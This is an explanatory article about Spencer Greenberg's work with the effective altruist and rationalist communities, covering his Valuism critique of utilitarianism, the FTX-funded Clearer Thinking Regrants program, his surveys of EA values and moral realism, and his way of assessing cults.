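# Spencer Greenberg on the effective altruism and rationalist communities: Valuism, surveys and controversies

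## Greenberg, Clearer Thinking and the two communities

Spencer Greenberg is a mathematician and entrepreneur who founded Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs psychology studies and publishes free interactive tools for reasoning and decision-making, and he hosts its podcast. He has taken part in the overlapping effective altruism and rationalist communities for most of their history, and has become a persistent and mostly friendly critic of both. He polls their members, interviews their leading figures and argues that many of them misdescribe their own values. He offers them an alternative to utilitarianism that he calls Valuism, a life philosophy of finding out what you value for its own sake and then using effective methods to create more of it.

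### Career and organisations

Greenberg studied applied mathematics at Columbia. In 2005, aged 22, he co-founded Rebellion Research, a quantitative hedge fund in New York, according to TIGER 21's *Spencer Greenberg*, a profile written while he was still its chief executive. He later completed a PhD in applied mathematics at New York University, specialising in machine learning, and then moved into psychology through Spark Wave, a company that builds the first version of a software product and then looks for a chief executive to run it. Its products include Mind Ease, an app for anxiety; GuidedTrack, a simple programming language for building surveys and behavioural studies; and Positly, which recruits study participants. Greenberg uses the last two for his own research, and Transparent Replications' *Meet the Team* credits him with a part in more than 100 psychology studies.

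Clearer Thinking is the best known of these projects. It had about 20 free tools in 2018 and now says it has more than 80, on subjects such as habits, cognitive biases and difficult decisions. Its weekly newsletter has over 400,000 subscribers, according to its *Our Mission*. It also runs Transparent Replications, which quickly repeats new psychology studies from prominent journals to see whether the results hold up. Estimates of how many people have used the tools differ. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Greenberg for 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice, put the number at over a million, while the figure on Clearer Thinking's page for Greenberg's 2026 book is "hundreds of thousands".

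Clearer Thinking offers most of its material for free, on reasoning that effective altruists would recognise. It calculates its impact as the number of people it reaches multiplied by the average value each of them gets, and it expects that charging would reduce its reach by more than it raised the average value. Grants and money from Spark Wave cover part of the cost. The organisation, which calls itself a not-for-profit, also sells memberships at $9 to $99 a month.

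### The two movements and the ethical terms

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members, usually called EAs, use evidence and reasoning to find and carry out the ways of helping others that do the most good. Typical causes are global poverty, the suffering of farmed animals, and catastrophes that could end or cripple civilisation. In the 2022 Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Critiquing Effective Altruism*, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, distinguished the question of how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time from the question of how much to give in the first place. Cotra thought EA had far more distinctive things to say about the first question. Greenberg added a third part of EA, "just the community". Much of his own work concerns what the community's members value, whom they trust, and how they behave towards one another.

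The rationalist community consists of the people and groups around the website LessWrong who try to reason and decide better. Unlike EA, it is organized around a method instead of a goal, and a rationalist may apply that method to a career or a health problem without any thought of charity. The two communities share people, money and concerns. Wikipedia's article *Rationalist community* lists the danger that advanced AI poses to human survival among the rationalists' main interests, and many EAs work on the same problem. The article also quotes the writer Tara Isabella Burton, who sees in rationalist culture a drive to improve the human condition "through hyper-utilitarian goals".

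Utilitarianism, broadly, is the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, with everyone's well-being counting equally. Greenberg usually criticizes the hedonic version, which holds that only happiness minus suffering matters, summed impartially over all conscious beings. On that view, friendship, honesty and knowledge are valuable only insofar as they increase happiness or reduce suffering. People can be effective altruists without being utilitarians. They can want each donation to do as much good as possible and still think that promises are binding or that truth is good in itself.

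Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels, so cruelty would stay wrong even if everyone approved of it. Anti-realists deny that any moral claims are true in this way. Whether happiness is the only good is a separate question, which neither position settles. Greenberg's argument about utilitarianism involves both questions, because he thinks many EAs accept anti-realism and utilitarianism together without a good reason for accepting utilitarianism.

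### Talks and small grants

In 2018 Greenberg spoke in San Francisco at EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference series. In the talk, *Intrinsic Values* (Greenberg, 2018), he told the audience that they probably had several intrinsic values, meaning things a person values for their own sake and not only as a means to something else, and that most people do not know all of theirs. He had already persuaded a large number of EAs to fill in a survey on the subject. The talk also shows the close ties between the two movements, because he referred his listeners to "goal factoring", a technique from the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops for the rationalist community.

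Money has moved in both directions between Greenberg and the two communities. In late 2021 Scott Alexander, who writes the rationalist blog Astral Codex Ten, gave Greenberg $40,000 in seed money for the replication project, chosen from 656 applications. Alexander wrote in *ACX Grants Results* that Greenberg had been involved in rationality and EA "about as long as either has existed".

Greenberg's organisation also gives grants. In April 2020, Clearer Thinking launched a micro-grants program that offered up to $595 to people who would design and build a short online module for its site (Muir, 2020). Earlier rounds had produced 21 tools by August 2023, when Greenberg advertised the third round on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Applicants only had to describe an idea in about 150 to 400 words, according to Clearer Thinking's *Micro Grants Application Guide 2023* (2023).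 The grants are tiny and pay for Clearer Thinking's own content, so they are better evidence of Greenberg's habit of recruiting from the EA Forum than of any influence over the movement's money. The program he ran in 2022 was much larger.

### The Regrants program and the FTX money

On 14 June 2022 Clearer Thinking (2022) invited applications to a new scheme, Clearer Thinking Regrants. It planned to make around 20 grants, each between $10,000 and "a conceivable maximum of $500,000", for projects that might substantially improve the future. The suggested areas were pandemics, AI risk, climate change and the collapse of civilisation. The current version of the announcement lists no funder.

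Clearer Thinking named its funder that September, on the rules page for a forecasting tournament. The money was to come from the FTX Future Fund, part of the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. The Future Fund had started in February 2022 and was already trying out regranting, in which outsiders choose where a large donor's money goes. FTX Future Fund's *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) describes budgets of roughly $250,000 to a few million dollars for independent grantmakers, with a first cohort of 21 people. Clearer Thinking wrote of recommending projects "to our funder", so it seems to have chosen the projects while the Future Fund kept control of the payments.

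The funder's tastes entered the selection at the first step. More than 630 projects applied, and two reviewers scored each one on its value to the world if it succeeded, on the plan, on the team, and on how well it fitted what the Future Fund wanted to support. As Clearer Thinking explained on the tournament page, it averaged the plan and team scores into a single confidence score and then took a geometric mean:

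score = (value × confidence × relevance)^(1/3)

A single low mark lowers a geometric mean much more than an ordinary average. A project that earned 9 out of 10 for value, 9 for confidence and 1 for relevance to the Future Fund would have an ordinary average of 6.3, but the formula would give it 4.3. Relevance to the funder therefore counted as much as value to the world, and a project far outside the Future Fund's interests had little chance however good it was. Clearer Thinking then rescaled each score against that reviewer's own mean and spread, so that a harsh reviewer would not ruin a project's chances, and averaged the two reviewers' scores. The top 58 projects went to a secret vote. After the vote and a few withdrawals, 37 finalists remained.

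For the last round, Greenberg opened the process to outsiders. Twenty-eight finalists agreed to let Clearer Thinking post their applications on Manifold, a prediction-market site, where anyone could bet on which projects would win a grant. This approach was very characteristic of the rationalist community. The prizes totalled $13,000, with $10,000 for the most successful forecasters and $3,000, in awards of $250, for the arguments or facts that did most to change the judges' minds. A market would resolve in a project's favour once Clearer Thinking selected it, even if the grant was never paid.

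In at least one case, the money never arrived. On 7 November 2022 Greenberg published a post on the EA Forum about promising projects the team had come across. Four days later FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Future Fund's staff resigned, leaving some researchers without grants they had been promised and others trying to return what they had received, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). Clearer Thinking updated the post to say that it was devastated, and told a reader that it was looking into what had happened to each recipient. The volcanologists Mike Cassidy and Lara Mani, whose plan to quantify the risk from very large eruptions was among the selected projects, commented that they, "like many others", had received nothing before the collapse, and asked whether anyone else could pay for the work.

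In its update, Clearer Thinking did not say how many projects had received money. It thanked the Future Fund team "for wanting to fund" the program, which is consistent with most of the money never having been paid out but does not prove it. FTX's philanthropy was the intended source of the grants, and Clearer Thinking had spent months selecting projects on its behalf. Greenberg had also hosted Bankman-Fried on his podcast before the collapse, and he later investigated what had gone wrong at FTX, his former partner.

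### Writing for both audiences

Greenberg kept publishing for both movements afterwards, but they have not received him equally. In June 2024 he posted a list of 35 free learning modules relevant to EAs, which got 72 points from readers' votes on the EA Forum and 6 on LessWrong. That gap is partly due to the title, which addresses EAs by name. But his argument that EAs should be Valuists instead of utilitarians had a similar gap, with 21 points on the EA Forum and 1 on LessWrong. These scores come from the post lists for spencerg, his username on both sites.

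His two LessWrong posts of 2026 did better there. The first, *What concerns people about AI*, published in March, reports an October 2025 survey in which Clearer Thinking asked 403 people in the United States, recruited through Positly, to rate 16 worries about AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation, including deepfakes, came top with an average of 3.2, followed by scams at 3.11 and authoritarian control at 3.05. Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially everything, is the worry around which much of the rationalist community organises itself, but it came thirteenth in a list that one LessWrong commenter drew up from the results. A sample of 403 from a recruitment platform cannot establish the exact order, and the commenter noted that neighbouring items were often too close to separate, but the gap between first and thirteenth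 place is harder to attribute to noise. The same commenter would have reversed the top five, because they considered deepfakes and scams minor compared with mass unemployment and concentrated power.

The second post, *A new rationalist self-improvement book* (May 2026), announced *The 12 Levers*, a self-help book by Greenberg and Jeremy Stevenson that went on sale that July. Greenberg called it "a rationalist/evidence oriented approach to self-improvement". He and Stevenson went through 106 popular self-help books and 23 kinds of therapy, extracted about 500 techniques and sorted them under 12 general strategies. The post is an advertisement, with free perks for anyone who pre-orders, but it spends much of its length on doubts. For instance, it cites a 2025 meta-analysis on cold showers and plunges that found lower stress 12 hours afterwards but no improvement immediately, or after 1, 24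 or 48 hours. Greenberg and Stevenson call that pattern "a bit concerning" and the evidence mixed at best.

### A participant's position

Other people have labelled Greenberg more readily than he has labelled himself. Alexander counted him as a veteran of both movements, and Wiblin said so many people in his own social circle were working with Greenberg that he struggled to keep track of the projects. Greenberg tends to talk about what he shares with EAs rather than whether he is one. When he introduced the 2022 episode on critiques of effective altruism, he called it "a topic that is very important to me", and then spoke of "effective altruists" in the third person.

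Greenberg gave his fullest account of himself in the 2018 talk, where he separated the values people hold about themselves, about those close to them, and about the world at large. He said that after reading some philosophy he had come to think that all his values about the world concerned the happiness and non-suffering of conscious beings, which is more or less what a hedonic utilitarian believes to be good. On further reflection he decided that he had been "mis-modeling" his own brain. Happiness and suffering still made up "a very large chunk" of those values, but he also cared that people believe true things and that nobody does great harm while trying to help. So when he tells utilitarian EAs that they may have misread themselves, he is describing a mistake he thinks he made. This makes him a sympathetic critic, but he may also be too quick to assume that others would change their minds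 as he did if they looked harder.

Neither of the 2026 posts suggests that he has moved away from either group. He announced the book on both the EA Forum and LessWrong, and was happy to call his own work "rationalist".

In Clearer Thinking's *Our 100th episode!* (2022), Greenberg guessed that he was more agreeable than about 78 per cent of people, and said that he wants his guests to feel good while they talk to him, even when he doubts what they are telling him. He prefers to ask for their reasons and let listeners judge. Many listeners had asked him in a survey to challenge guests more, and he said he was trying to. He also said that he gets less angry than most people on Twitter because "there is no opposing team to me".

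## Valuism and the argument against utilitarianism among effective altruists

In Clearer Thinking's *Trying to convince Spencer to be a utilitarian* (2025), a podcast debate with the philosopher Tyler John, Greenberg recalls that his utilitarian period began in high school. He read Jeremy Bentham, one of the theory's founders, and felt that Bentham had written down what he already believed. Later he decided that moral claims are neither true nor false, which left him wondering how to choose what to do if nothing is objectively right. *Valuism* (Greenberg and Ace, 2023) sets out the answer he reached after years of thinking about it. Amber Dawn Ace, who helped him organise and explain the ideas, is not a Valuist.

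### How Valuism works

Greenberg uses "value" in a psychological sense. He thinks that when you picture a state of the world, your brain can judge how good or bad it is. The judgement is positive if you picture someone you love being happy, but you probably feel nothing either way if you picture an extra stone on a pile on some mountain. Your values are facts about these judgements, and you can be wrong about what your values are.

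It is easy to mistake instrumental values for intrinsic ones because money and happiness both seem good when you picture them, though most people value money only for what it gets them. Greenberg separates the two kinds of value by asking whether you would still value something if nothing else good came of it. Money would be worthless if it bought nothing, brought no prestige and could not be burned for warmth, but almost everyone would still see their own happiness as good. In a harder case invented by Greenberg and Ace, a woman called Althea thinks she values freedom for its own sake, until she imagines free people who are no happier than unfree ones and finds that she no longer cares whether they are free. Clearer Thinking's Intrinsic Values Test takes people through a similar exercise for 92 candidate values.

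Valuing also differs from wanting and from being convinced by an argument. A devout nun may feel strong sexual desire and still judge a world in which she has acted on it to be worse. A friend might convince you, by reasoning you cannot fault, that destroying plants is bad, while you still feel nothing at the thought of a destroyed plant. Greenberg and Ace allow that an intellectual conviction of this kind can become a real value over time.

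Most people have several intrinsic values, which compete for time and money. A Valuist weighs how much they care about each one and how easily they can create more of it in the situation, and treats none as worthless. Valuism provides no exchange rate between values. Greenberg's own list includes honesty and kindness, and if a friend shows him a bad manuscript, he has to weigh the two, as he presumably would without Valuism. The method is more useful for avoiding the mistake of letting one value override the rest. Greenberg and Ace think people often make this mistake in debate, when they cannot think of a reply to a better-read opponent and conclude that they must care only about everyone's happiness.

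The emphasis on effective methods supposedly follows from having values at all, since anyone who wants more of something prefers methods that produce more of it. That seems right for happiness but less so for sticking to commitments, which is also on Greenberg's list. He would not obviously honour that value by breaking one promise so that two strangers keep theirs.

Valuism can sound like preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy as many preferences as possible, whoever holds them, but a Valuist starts from their own values. In the debate with John, Greenberg illustrates preference utilitarianism by imagining someone who secretly spies on a person in the shower and will never be found out. The victim feels no harm but would have strongly preferred privacy, so a preference utilitarian can count the spying as wrong. A Valuist may find that they value respecting other people's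 wishes, as most people probably would, but Valuism does not require this or give a stranger's wishes equal weight. A Valuist also sets aside cravings that they do not value on reflection. Preference utilitarianism is a theory of right action, whereas Greenberg says there is no moral imperative to be a Valuist.

### Whether anyone values only happiness

Later in the same series, in *Should Effective Altruists be Valuists instead of utilitarians?*, Greenberg and Ace apply this to EAs who hold that impartial happiness is the only thing of value. They argue that this view doesn't accurately describe anyone's mind, that believing it can lead to burnout, and that it is usually incoherent for someone who rejects moral realism.

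In their best-known test of the psychological claim, Greenberg and Ace ask whether you would let someone you love suffer terribly for a 1% chance of sparing 101 strangers the same suffering. The expected number of strangers spared is 0.01 × 101 = 1.01, which is more than the one person who suffers, so a hedonic utilitarian who maximizes expected value accepts, despite the 99% chance that the loved one suffers for nothing. Greenberg and Ace expect even committed utilitarians to find that their brains reject the trade.

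However, it mixes loyalty with dislike of risk. Someone who cared only about total happiness could still refuse because they dislike long odds. A cleaner test of loyalty would offer the certain rescue of two strangers in exchange for the loved one. Greenberg thinks people care about risk separately. In the debate he describes a bet, which he suggests naming after Sam Bankman-Fried, with a 51% chance of doubling all the happiness in the world and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Its expected value is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 times the present total, so a strict maximizer would take it every time it was offered, even though the world would have only about a 0.1% chance of still existing after ten rounds.

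Two of the other tests avoid the problem. One is whether you think it is just as good for one person to have all the happiness as for many to share it. The other is whether you would prefer a world of microscopic, dim, orgasming robots to a slightly less happy world of intelligent beings pursuing their goals. Greenberg and Ace also make an evolutionary argument that other kinds of brains would have outcompeted purely impartial ones long ago. They admit they cannot prove that no such person exists, and somebody could still reason their way into unusual values that evolution did not favor.

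John is a good test case because he spent ten years doing that. He told Greenberg that three years earlier he would have said you should give your organs to maggots if the maggots would enjoy them enough. He now thinks he was probably in bad faith. After his partner died in 2022, he cared deeply about carrying out what she had wanted, which made little sense under his theory. He now describes a utilitarian part of himself and a part that cares about other things as "roommates in the same brain". This is only one man's report, but he had strong reasons to resist the conclusion.

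These arguments do not bear on whether utilitarianism is correct as a theory of what is right. A moral realist who replied to Greenberg and Ace on the EA Forum made this point by citing the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who held that philosophy is about what people ought to think, whatever they do think. The realist thinks it is irrational to prefer counting blades of grass to seeing a film one would enjoy. A realist can also admit to loving their children more than strangers and regard this as human weakness. Greenberg does not really dispute this, and told John that the claims on values and burnout were about psychology.

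The realist still has to show that happiness is the only good, and claimed that this was self-evident. Another commenter objected that a Catholic could say the same about dogma. The realist answered that Europeans rejected negative numbers for centuries, even though the numbers were sound. But mathematicians could show that negative numbers were useful, and the realist had no comparable demonstration for the claim about happiness.

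The psychology matters much more for an anti-realist. An EA who says "utilitarianism just describes my values" is making a claim about their own mind, and the thought experiments are evidence against it. That evidence isn't conclusive, because reflection can also show that something we seemed to value for its own sake is only a means to something else. John argues that many things we seem to value, such as rights, turn out to matter because they make people happy, which is what Althea discovers about freedom. Greenberg agrees that this is true of many values but not all, though his method doesn't guarantee that he is right about everyone.

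### Burnout and the demands of effective altruism

According to Greenberg and Ace, people who believe that only utility matters try to suppress everything else they care about, and the effort can end in severe burnout. Greenberg has seen this "quite a few times", and he and Ace link to one person's account of it but give no figures.

The 2022 Clearer Thinking episode with Ajeya Cotra and Michael Nielsen, a writer who has worked on quantum computing and open science, describes the pressure in more detail. Greenberg read out Nick Cammarata's recollection that in early 2016 his inner voice converted the price of a dinner into a fraction of a life he could have saved, and that most EAs he told thought this was reasonable. He also read Peter Singer's account of Julia Wise, an EA who decided that having children would be immoral because of the time and money it would take from others. She told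 her father, "My happiness is not the point", and later realised that the decision was making her miserable. Greenberg noted that she had since changed her views.

A belief in only one value may not have caused any of this. Someone who thinks friendship and honesty are good in themselves can still believe that a few thousand dollars would save a life, and feel sick about spending it on a holiday. The harm may come from a belief about how much one owes to others. Cotra suggested a further explanation, that EA attracts people who already feel a strong pull to give a lot of themselves. If so, some of them would have been hard on themselves in any community.

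Still, her own story fits Greenberg's account quite well. She used to sort her motives into altruism and selfishness, and had to count calling her parents or helping a depressed friend as selfish, although neither was fun. She came to resent this. Now she says she has many values, only some of them utilitarian, which is close to what a Valuist would advise. She still pushes herself, but compares the effect to a Laffer curve, the idea that raising a tax rate brings in more revenue up to a point and less beyond it. In her view, some pressure gets more done, but too much provokes internal resistance.

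Nielsen complained that EA has a very clear principle that leads people into this quandary but no equally clear principle for getting out, so they rely on their friends. He contrasted it with Mormon tithing, where the church asks for 10% and members can feel at ease once they have paid. Cotra pointed to the similar 10% pledge run by Giving What We Can, and to EA employers who expect normal hours, but she doubted that any principle could settle the matter. Valuism only partly answers Nielsen. It gives people a reason to keep something back, because they also value their own happiness and their friends, but it doesn't specify how much they must give before they can stop feeling guilty.

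Utilitarians can respond that looking after their own happiness helps them do more good. The realist on the forum already felt comfortable investing in personal happiness, because doing so prevents burnout and nobody is born a perfect utilitarian. Greenberg is suspicious of this kind of reasoning, having heard EAs defend friendship by saying it makes them more effective altruists. Cotra agreed that it involved some rationalization, though she thought happiness does usually make people more productive. But the argument justifies friendship only to the extent that it helps people do more good elsewhere.

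### "Should" without moral truth

In his argument about coherence, Greenberg thinks "you should do X" makes sense only with a goal attached, as in "you should do X if you want Y". A moral realist can say that people are obligated to maximize happiness whatever their goals, but an anti-realist can't. For an anti-realist, the goal has to come from what somebody values, and people value more than happiness. Greenberg concludes that an anti-realist has no grounds for saying that people should pursue happiness alone.

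In Clearer Thinking's *Mapping metaethics* (2023), Lance Bush, a researcher in moral psychology, supports the first step. When he says he had a reason to fetch a glass of water, he means that fetching it served one of his goals, such as quenching his thirst. He says that realists who speak of reasons independent of anyone's goals explain the term using similar terms and finally call it unanalysable. Greenberg also finds "should" extremely hard to define without reference to any goal.

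Greenberg set out the argument at length in an August 2022 essay, *Tensions between moral anti-realism and effective altruism*, which discusses objections he had gathered from EAs and philosophers. His later essay with Ace reports that few of the EAs he talked to could explain how their utilitarianism fitted with their anti-realism, and that those who tried gave quite different explanations. This is a real finding about a group in which most respondents to his own Twitter poll were not moral realists, but it does not settle whether the position is incoherent. John replied on the forum with defences of it from the philosophical literature.

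One is fictionalism, the view that it can make sense to talk as if there were moral truths even though there are none. This explains why an anti-realist might keep using the word "should", but not why the fiction ought to be utilitarian. To choose between fictions, a person would have to ask what they want one for, and the answer would depend on their values.

Constructivists hold that there are real "shoulds" but that our own attitudes create them. If those attitudes are plural, the "shoulds" will be too, so this defence depends on another on John's list, which is that we value things in different ways and may choose to act only on the values we endorse. Someone may notice that they care less about people who live far away and decline to endorse that, as they might with a prejudice they grew up with. I see no contradiction in their then being an anti-realist who values many things but acts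 on only one of them.

John also argued that even people with several values should let utilitarian considerations dominate, given how much welfare matters to them and how much they can do about it. Greenberg could accept most of this argument because it treats happiness as the weightiest value but not the only one.

Greenberg replied that ordinary EAs do not use these defences, so the defences cannot be why they believe what they believe. He agreed to make it clearer that the post was about beliefs rather than the truth. John skimmed the 2022 essay and said that it covered many of the ideas he had in mind and that he responded to it very differently. The exchange narrows Greenberg's claim considerably, because a position with a good defence is coherent even if most people who hold it have never heard the defence. Greenberg can fairly say only that many EAs hold the combination without having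 worked out why.

Greenberg asked Cotra, who is an anti-realist, why her utilitarian side should win if nothing makes it objectively right. She answered that it is the most verbal and developed part of her and always wants more, whereas the part that wants to be a good daughter has never wanted to be the best possible daughter. She added that this was a psychological explanation of why her utilitarian side is pushier, not a moral one.

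Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on ethics for anti-realists, suggests that ethical thought is best understood as a very general way of deciding what to do, rather than as a way of describing moral facts. On this view, a person who settles on utilitarianism is making a decision, so Greenberg's thought experiments could not show that they had misreported anything. Greenberg could still ask what they based the decision on.

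### The debate with Tyler John

Greenberg asked John that question in August 2025. John is also an anti-realist. When he calls utilitarianism true, he means that it best expresses his considered values and that he recommends it to others. John put the chance that Greenberg would become a utilitarian after working through all the arguments at one in 20.

John first argued from utilitarianism's track record. Bentham, John Stuart Mill and their circle wanted to abolish slavery, give women the vote and decriminalize homosexuality long before most people agreed, and John compared this to a scientific theory whose predictions come true. The comparison is awkward for an anti-realist, because if there are no moral facts, other people came to share the utilitarians' values but did not confirm a prediction.

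He also used a thought experiment from John Harsanyi. Suppose you must choose the principles for a society without knowing who you will be in it, with an equal chance of being anyone. If the *n* people in it have welfare *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, your expected welfare is

(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

For a fixed population, average welfare is highest where total welfare is highest, so a self-interested chooser picks utilitarianism. Greenberg replied that the argument assumes people should maximize the average, when they might care about the median or the worst case, and that they care only about welfare. He then proposed that the chooser should not know what they will value either. John liked this idea and said he would probably want a society that gave everyone equal power to pursue their own values, which is very different from maximizing happiness.

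John argued mainly from the example of a graduate seminar in which people test every moral theory against every hard case and see which they end up endorsing. Greenberg kept asking what the endorsement rests on. He wanted to see a proof if there was one, and thought that without one, endorsement looked like one more intrinsic value. John thought that being moved by an argument was a different mental process from caring about one's family, but could not say exactly what it was. He conceded that it might fit into Greenberg's scheme, then suggested that Greenberg might merely be endorsing Valuism.

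If Greenberg is right about endorsement, Valuism can accommodate the people he was arguing against. Someone could intrinsically value living by an impartial principle above everything else, and so be both a Valuist and very nearly a utilitarian. Greenberg and Ace had already allowed that intellectual convictions can become values.

### The two values of effective altruists

Greenberg instead sees EAs as sharing two strong values, impartial happiness first and truth-seeking second. In his view, they know about the first but often overlook the second. He has watched EAs go through "mental gymnastics" to show that seeking truth increases happiness, when they could just say that they care about truth. He thinks that valuing truth also explains why many of them dislike lying and even persuasive marketing.

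A more ordinary explanation is that EAs value truth for practical reasons. A movement that relies on evidence to choose charities has good reason to prize accuracy, and one that asks for donations has good reason not to deceive people. Greenberg's own subtraction test could help tell the difference. Would EAs still want people to believe the truth if it made nobody happier? He also says that these are his own top two values about the world at large, so he may be projecting them onto people he likes.

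He predicts that almost all EAs who become Valuists would still spend a large share of their time and energy on improving the world, but would feel freer to look after themselves and the people they love. John has watched the community move from utilitarianism towards a mixture of values over the past decade, and finds it "kind of sad".

### People with terrible values

John's hardest question for Valuism came from his own past. In his first year at college, he said, he was an evangelical Christian and would have reported on the Intrinsic Values Test that homosexuality was intrinsically disgusting and that he valued only God. By the end of his degree he was a utilitarian and an animal rights activist. His younger self would have seen the ethics classes as a disaster, and a conscientious Valuist in that position might have avoided them.

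Greenberg has a partial answer. Some values depend on beliefs about the world, so a person who stops believing in God will probably stop valuing worship. People also mistake their parents' or their church's values for their own, and careful reflection can correct that. But somebody might reflect carefully, get all the facts right and still value cruelty. Valuists can oppose that person based on their own values, and can point out that almost everyone cares about others to some extent, but they cannot say that the person has misunderstood Valuism. When John pressed him on whether people must follow their intrinsic values at all, Greenberg said that he was only offering a life philosophy, which people could take or leave, and admitted that this let him off "a little too easily".

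A realist can at least say that the cruel person is wrong. Bush doubts that saying so achieves much if moral facts are just natural facts, such as facts about what reduces suffering, because a person could accept all of them without changing how they act.

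## What his surveys and cult assessment show

Five years before Greenberg and Ace argued that many EAs misread their own values, Greenberg had surveyed people about theirs. Clearer Thinking's *Which intrinsic values set different demographic groups apart?* (2018) describes the study. Participants marked each of 60 things a person might value as something they did not value, valued only as a means, or would still value if they got nothing else from it. Greenberg recruited them through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and posts on his own Facebook page and in the Effective Altruism Facebook group.

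### What effective altruists say they value

Many people find the idea of an intrinsic value confusing, so Greenberg dropped anyone who did badly on a short quiz about it or could not define it. This cost him about 30% of the data, and a larger share of the non-EAs than of the EAs. Of the 215 people left, 81 fully identified as effective altruists, 66 did so partly and 68 did not. For each of the 60 values he then fitted a linear regression:

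V = b₀ + b₁(politics) + b₂(age) + b₃(gender) + b₄(EA)

Here V is whether the person holds the value intrinsically, and b₄ measures how far EAs differ from non-EAs of the same politics, age and gender. It does not measure what EAs care about most. 77% of respondents intrinsically valued their own happiness, but this was common in every group, so it is not on any group's list of distinguishing values.

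Conservatives stood out most for wanting God to be pleased with them, liberals for wanting animals to be happy, women for wanting humans to be kind to each other, and men for wanting more pleasure for themselves. The seven values most associated with being an EA all concern pleasure, happiness or suffering. The first five are about strangers and animals, and the last two are about people the respondent knows. Non-EAs were more likely to value loving other people and continuing to care about them, which is roughly what you would expect if EAs tend to see love as a means to happiness.

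Greenberg's data support his view that impartial happiness is a distinctive value of EAs, but not his view that truth-seeking is the other one. The 60 values included believing true things and avoiding saying false things. Both are among the seven values most associated with being older, but neither is among those most associated with being an EA. Perhaps EAs do value truth, but so did everyone else in the sample, since many of the non-EAs may have come from Greenberg's Facebook page. Or EAs may overlook this value in themselves, which would make his claim very hard to test by asking people.

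Most of the committed EAs probably came from the EA Facebook group and many of the others from Mechanical Turk. The two pools may differ in education or religion, which the regression did not control for. The regression also produced 240 coefficients, four for each value, so about 12 would pass the usual 5% test even if the groups were identical.

Comparing groups also can't show whether anybody values only happiness. To test that, anyone could use the anonymized data Clearer Thinking published to count how many of the 81 full EAs marked only happiness as intrinsically valuable. A low count would support Greenberg quite strongly, because these people had every reason to answer as utilitarians would. A high count would be harder to interpret, since he thinks EAs who say they value only happiness are mistaken about themselves.

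In *What listeners think Spencer's wrong about* (Greenberg, 2025), a podcast episode in which he answered his critics, he defended self-report in general. People will admit embarrassing things when they are anonymous, he said, and more than 20% of respondents to one anonymous survey admitted cheating on a partner. But he also said that researchers should avoid asking about things people cannot observe in themselves. Intrinsic values may well be among those things. In later work, his team sorted thousands of submitted values into 22 categories and found hardly any that were harmful in themselves. This slightly eases the worry about Valuists with terrible values, though someone who valued cruelty might not report it.

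### Polls on moral realism

Greenberg has less evidence on metaethics. He and Ace offer only one figure, the anti-realist majority in his Twitter poll. People who answer his polls have probably read some of his arguments against realism, so they may not be typical.

However, Birnbaum (2025) got a similar result from a different crowd in *Informal Poll on Moral Realism Among EAs at EAG Bay Area*. Birnbaum and a friend asked about 50 people at an EA conference whether they were moral realists, explaining the term to anyone who didn't know it. There were roughly two anti-realists for every realist, although Birnbaum had expected the share of realists to be high. If the 50 had been a random sample of EAs, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, so anti-realists would still be a majority. The sample was not random, but two unrepresentative polls that agree are stronger evidence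 than one. Greenberg's complaint is about people who combine anti-realism with utilitarianism, and we can't work out how many of them there are from the share of anti-realists alone.

### Independent data on values and burnout

Psychologists with no stake in Valuism have since studied EAs more carefully. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (PNAS Nexus, October 2025), Law, Syropoulos and colleagues compared 119 EAs with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the public with similar demographics. The EAs scored highest on impartial beneficence, the principle that one should do the most good regardless of who benefits. They also gave friends and family less moral concern than either of the other groups did, and cared less than the public about reciprocity, authority and property.

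This fits Greenberg's description of what EAs value most. EAs also cared about reducing harm as much as the public did, which fits his claim that they have other values. Their lower scores on friends and family fit less clearly, because a questionnaire can't show whether EAs are denying a loyalty they feel, as Greenberg would expect, or really do care somewhat less.

The largest difference, which may worry EAs more, was in accepting harm to a few people for the good of many. On average, EAs scored 0.96 standard deviations above the public and 1.18 above the organ donors. The movement's founding texts reject this principle. Law and colleagues warn that some EAs may have been signalling that they are consequentialists, people who judge acts by their results, rather than saying what they would do. The study did not test whether any of them would act on the principle.

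One result bears on Greenberg's prediction that EAs who became Valuists would still give a great deal. Among the EAs, neither impartial beneficence nor breadth of moral concern predicted the share of their time and money they reported giving. If the most impartial EAs don't give more than the rest, an EA who became a little less impartial might not give less. This support is weak because it is a correlation within a group whose members nearly all score high, but it is stronger than the evidence Greenberg had for his prediction.

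None of this tests his claim that believing in a single value leads to burnout. The closest independent evidence comes from the 2018 EA Survey, a questionnaire for members of the movement, in which about 1,600 people answered an optional set of personality questions. Men in their twenties and thirties scored a little under 0.4 standard deviations lower on neuroticism, the tendency to be anxious and easily upset, than men of the same age in the general population. One would not expect this if a large share of the movement were close to burning out. But burnout is a condition people develop rather than a stable trait like neuroticism, and anyone who had burned out badly enough to leave the movement probably would not have filled in its survey. A proper test would follow EAs over several years and compare burnout among those who think only happiness matters with burnout among those who don't.

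### How the cult assessment works

According to LessWrong's *Criticisms of the rationalist movement*, people have called the site a cult "on numerous occasions", with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays drew the rationalist community together, as its leader. Greenberg's organisation has a tool for assessing such claims about any group.

Greenberg treats cults as a matter of degree. In his July 2025 episode he described a typical cult as having one leader or a few, whom members credit with special knowledge or abilities. The group cuts itself off from society, discourages members from looking for information elsewhere, and demands conformity. Members make sacrifices that largely benefit the leader, and either they or the leader behave unethically. The Peoples Temple, whose members died in a mass murder and suicide in 1978, had all of these features, while he guessed that a multi-level marketing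 group might be 60% of the way to being a cult. When a listener objected that some cults are good, Greenberg replied that benefits such as companionship and a shared mission come from tight-knit communities, which can provide them without the isolation and exploitation.

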